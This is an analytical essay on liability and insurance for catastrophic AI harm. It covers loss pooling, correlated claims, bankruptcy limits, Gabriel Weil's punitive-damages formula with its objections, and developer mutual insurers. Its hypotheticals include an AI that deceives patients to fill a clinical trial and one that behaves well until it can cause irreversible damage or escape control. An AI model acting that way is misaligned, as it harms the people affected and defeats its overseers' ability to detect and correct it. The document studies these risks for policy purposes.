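Pooling five policies cuts the cost of covering each one by more than half if the limit is $100 million, but raises it if the limit is $10 billion. Pooling 100 policies would help even at the higher limit, because the insurer could spread the largest possible payout over all of them, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Insurers could therefore make pooling work by setting a low limit, but one claim in 40 would exceed $100 million, and the developer or its victims would have to bear the rest.

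A limit caps the size of each claim but not the number of claims that arrive together. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) discusses heavy tails and two kinds of dependence. One is tail dependence, in which extreme losses tend to happen together even if ordinary ones don't. Two banks' chatbots might make unrelated mistakes all year and then fail on the same day because of a single attack. The other is micro-correlation, a link between policies so weak that an insurer might overlook it.

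Weak correlations between policies matter because they add up across a portfolio, while the independent part of the losses tends to cancel out. Suppose every pair of policies has a correlation of only 0.01, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that losses move in step. If two insurers have 1,000 such policies each, the correlation between their total losses is 0.91, so they would gain little by reinsuring each other. Kousky and Cooke found this pattern in American flood insurance, where claims in two randomly chosen counties were only weakly correlated but totals for large groups of counties rose and fell together. They also show that, to stay solvent, an insurer facing such losses may have to charge more than its customers will pay.

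### Harms that no payment can make good

Insurance money can pay to rebuild a factory or replace lost wages. After a death, it can still help the family, though it can't bring the person back. Human extinction would leave no families, courts or insurers, and Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against it.

People might survive a lasting loss of human control, which Trout and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An insurer could pay the survivors only if banks and courts still worked. Even then, the money would not restore people's power to decide their own future, and it might be of little use if they no longer controlled what the economy produced. Even perfectly accurate odds would not make a policy useful against either harm.

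Long before that point, a developer's liability ends at bankruptcy. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. American regulators value a life at about $10 million in cost-benefit analyses, so the total would be about $10 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion would lose everything after the first 100,000 deaths and pay nothing for the other 900,000.

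The law professor Gabriel Weil gave a starker example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A developer has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives $80,000 trillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. Society's expected loss is therefore $80 billion, against an expected gain of $50 billion, even without counting future generations. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 million, so the bet looks excellent to its shareholders.

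### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks when a smaller, related harm occurs. Tort law lets people sue over harm that doesn't involve a broken contract. Normally the defendant pays compensatory damages, which match the harm. Courts can add punitive damages in some cases, and Weil would use these to charge the developer for the much larger harm it risked.

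In one of his examples, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a dangerous new drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives some of them, and they fall ill. The developer presumably believed the system was safe, but could not have been sure that any fault would show up in such a limited way. The patients can sue, and a court can consider how much worse the result might have been.

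Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages S for one plaintiff are:

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes for which nobody could collect compensation. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. E_P is 1 if precautions that halved the risk of the injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

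Suppose releasing the system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The loss would be $10 trillion, so N is $1 billion. If 100 patients each suffer $2 million of harm, and the developer should have known this would happen, C_T is $200 million. Each patient's share is 1%, so if the injuries are all equally related to the catastrophe, each patient receives $10 million in punitive damages on top of the $2 million.

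The calculation changes if the smaller harm had only a 10% chance of happening. C_T is then $20 million, each patient's share is 10%, and punitive damages rise to $100 million per patient, or $10 billion in total. That total suits Weil's purpose, because a 10% chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion, equal to N. Weil suggests that courts could estimate C_T from the harm that the system actually did. Here, that method would produce a total award of only $1 billion, so the developer's expected cost would be $100 million instead of $1 billion.

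### Whether anyone could pay the damages

Insurability is a problem for Weil's punitive damages scheme as well. If the system also had a one in a million chance of causing extinction, the expected harm that the damages must cover would rise by $80 billion. If the smaller harm that triggers the award had a 10% chance of occurring, the punitive damages would exceed $800 billion. Few developers could pay that, so the award would be limited by what developers can pay, which is the problem it was meant to avoid.

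Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. Compensatory damages would deal with losses below a threshold, and punitive damages with the risk of losses above it. He told AXRP that existing policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, though his paper assumed that insurers could cover up to $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that could show it had bought more cover. He still defends the approach, and Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which he was to pair punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities.

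But some American states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, because the damages would hardly punish a company that could pass them on to an insurer. Trout and colleagues point out that limiting or banning punitive damages would make developers easier to insure, while Weil wants to expand them. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends both expanding punitive damages and making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI.

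The two aims are in tension. An insurer that covers punitive damages has to predict the behavior of both juries and models, and will charge for that, while one that excludes them has less reason to care about catastrophes. Weil also supports strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) raises a related concern about this rule. If it greatly increases the cost of insurance, the people it should protect may lose more than they gain in safety.

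### Whether courts could estimate the risk

In his proposal for a public insurer, Trout makes four objections to Weil's use of punitive damages. It would be a major legal novelty and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Smaller harms clearly related to catastrophes might be hard to find. Courts would have to estimate the risk case by case. The resulting awards would be such a noisy signal that developers might not take more care.

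Weil accepts that the legal change is large. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that awards should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages. In the clinical trial, the award was five times the compensation if the harm was certain but 50 times if its probability was 10%. Weil doubts that judges will adopt his scheme on their own. State legislatures could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and a statute that gave developers advance notice might also address some of the constitutional concerns.

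He would have juries listen to experts when making the estimate, as they already do when they put a price on pain. The experts would break the catastrophe into steps. If tests suggested a 1 in 10 chance that a system could carry out some disaster, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would do so if it could, the combined chance would be 1 in 10,000. Adding up the known routes to disaster would give a minimum for N, since there may be others that nobody has thought of. Juries would have to ask what a reasonable developer should have believed at the time, and not let the accident raise the estimate.

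The experts might disagree enormously. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI under this rule over the break-in of July 2026, one expert might have said that the test carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and another 1 in 10 million. N would have been $1 billion on the first estimate and $1 million on the second.

Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This works for a company that can pay every award. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $2 billion or $18 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer worth $10 billion would pay either $2 billion or $10 billion, an average of $6 billion. So the noise that Trout worries about weakens the scheme most for developers already close to bankruptcy.

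The economist Robin Hanson earlier suggested a fixed formula. Damages would rise with the number of danger signs an accident showed, which would give juries less freedom to choose a figure. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that people would still argue about whether each sign was present, though he would welcome a better formula in legislation.

He also argues that disagreement about the risk favours liability over regulation, since a regulator must know how large the risk is and what to do about it. But a regulator doesn't always need to know the size of the risk. It can require a developer to seal its test environment properly without estimating the chance of extinction, while a jury needs some such estimate to calculate N.

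More fundamentally, the scheme works poorly for any catastrophe that is unlikely to follow a smaller harm, as Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. A system that behaved well until it could do irreversible damage would give nobody a reason to sue beforehand. Weil points out that the scheme can work even if no smaller accidents happen, as long as developers expect that they probably would. But that expectation could lead developers to prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil agreed in an online comment that this was a potential problem. His answer is to award punitive damages only if the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A court would then have to judge which precautions those were, which may be as hard as estimating the risk.

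### What developers could insure among themselves

The nuclear industry provides a model for the mutual insurer that Trout wants frontier developers to form. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators realised that they had little insurance for damage to their own plants. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and accredit plants, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to back it. The mutual charges less for plants that do well in inspections. This may be partly why American plants became safer after the accident.

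A mutual would help cover larger losses, because developers could supply capital that insurers won't. If five developers each promised $20 billion, they would have $100 billion, twice the $50 billion threshold. But they would owe the money just when a disaster at one of them had damaged all their businesses. An industry-funded backstop would have the same problem.

Five members are also too few to pool much risk, especially if the losses have heavy tails. The members use similar methods, so one newly discovered weakness might affect all of them. Trout and colleagues therefore see a mutual as one layer of cover. It would draw on the expertise of ordinary insurers and reinsurers and leave the largest losses to a public backstop.

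The proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would achieve something similar by law. If a disaster cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other frontier developers would jointly owe the rest. For example, if five developers were worth $200 billion each and one caused $600 billion of damage, that developer would lose everything and the other four would owe $100 billion each. The arrangement resembles the associations through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor.

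The developer that causes the disaster still loses no more than $200 billion, so its own incentive to take care hardly changes. But its rivals now have $400 billion at stake, so they have the same reason to watch it as members of a mutual would. They would still need access to its secrets and some way to make it stop. A mutual could require both in its contracts, and could charge a reckless member more before anything went wrong.

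A mutual insurer's capital would be no use against extinction or a lasting loss of control. The insurer could help only by stopping a member from taking the risk, and a member that disagreed could leave unless the law made membership a condition of training frontier models.
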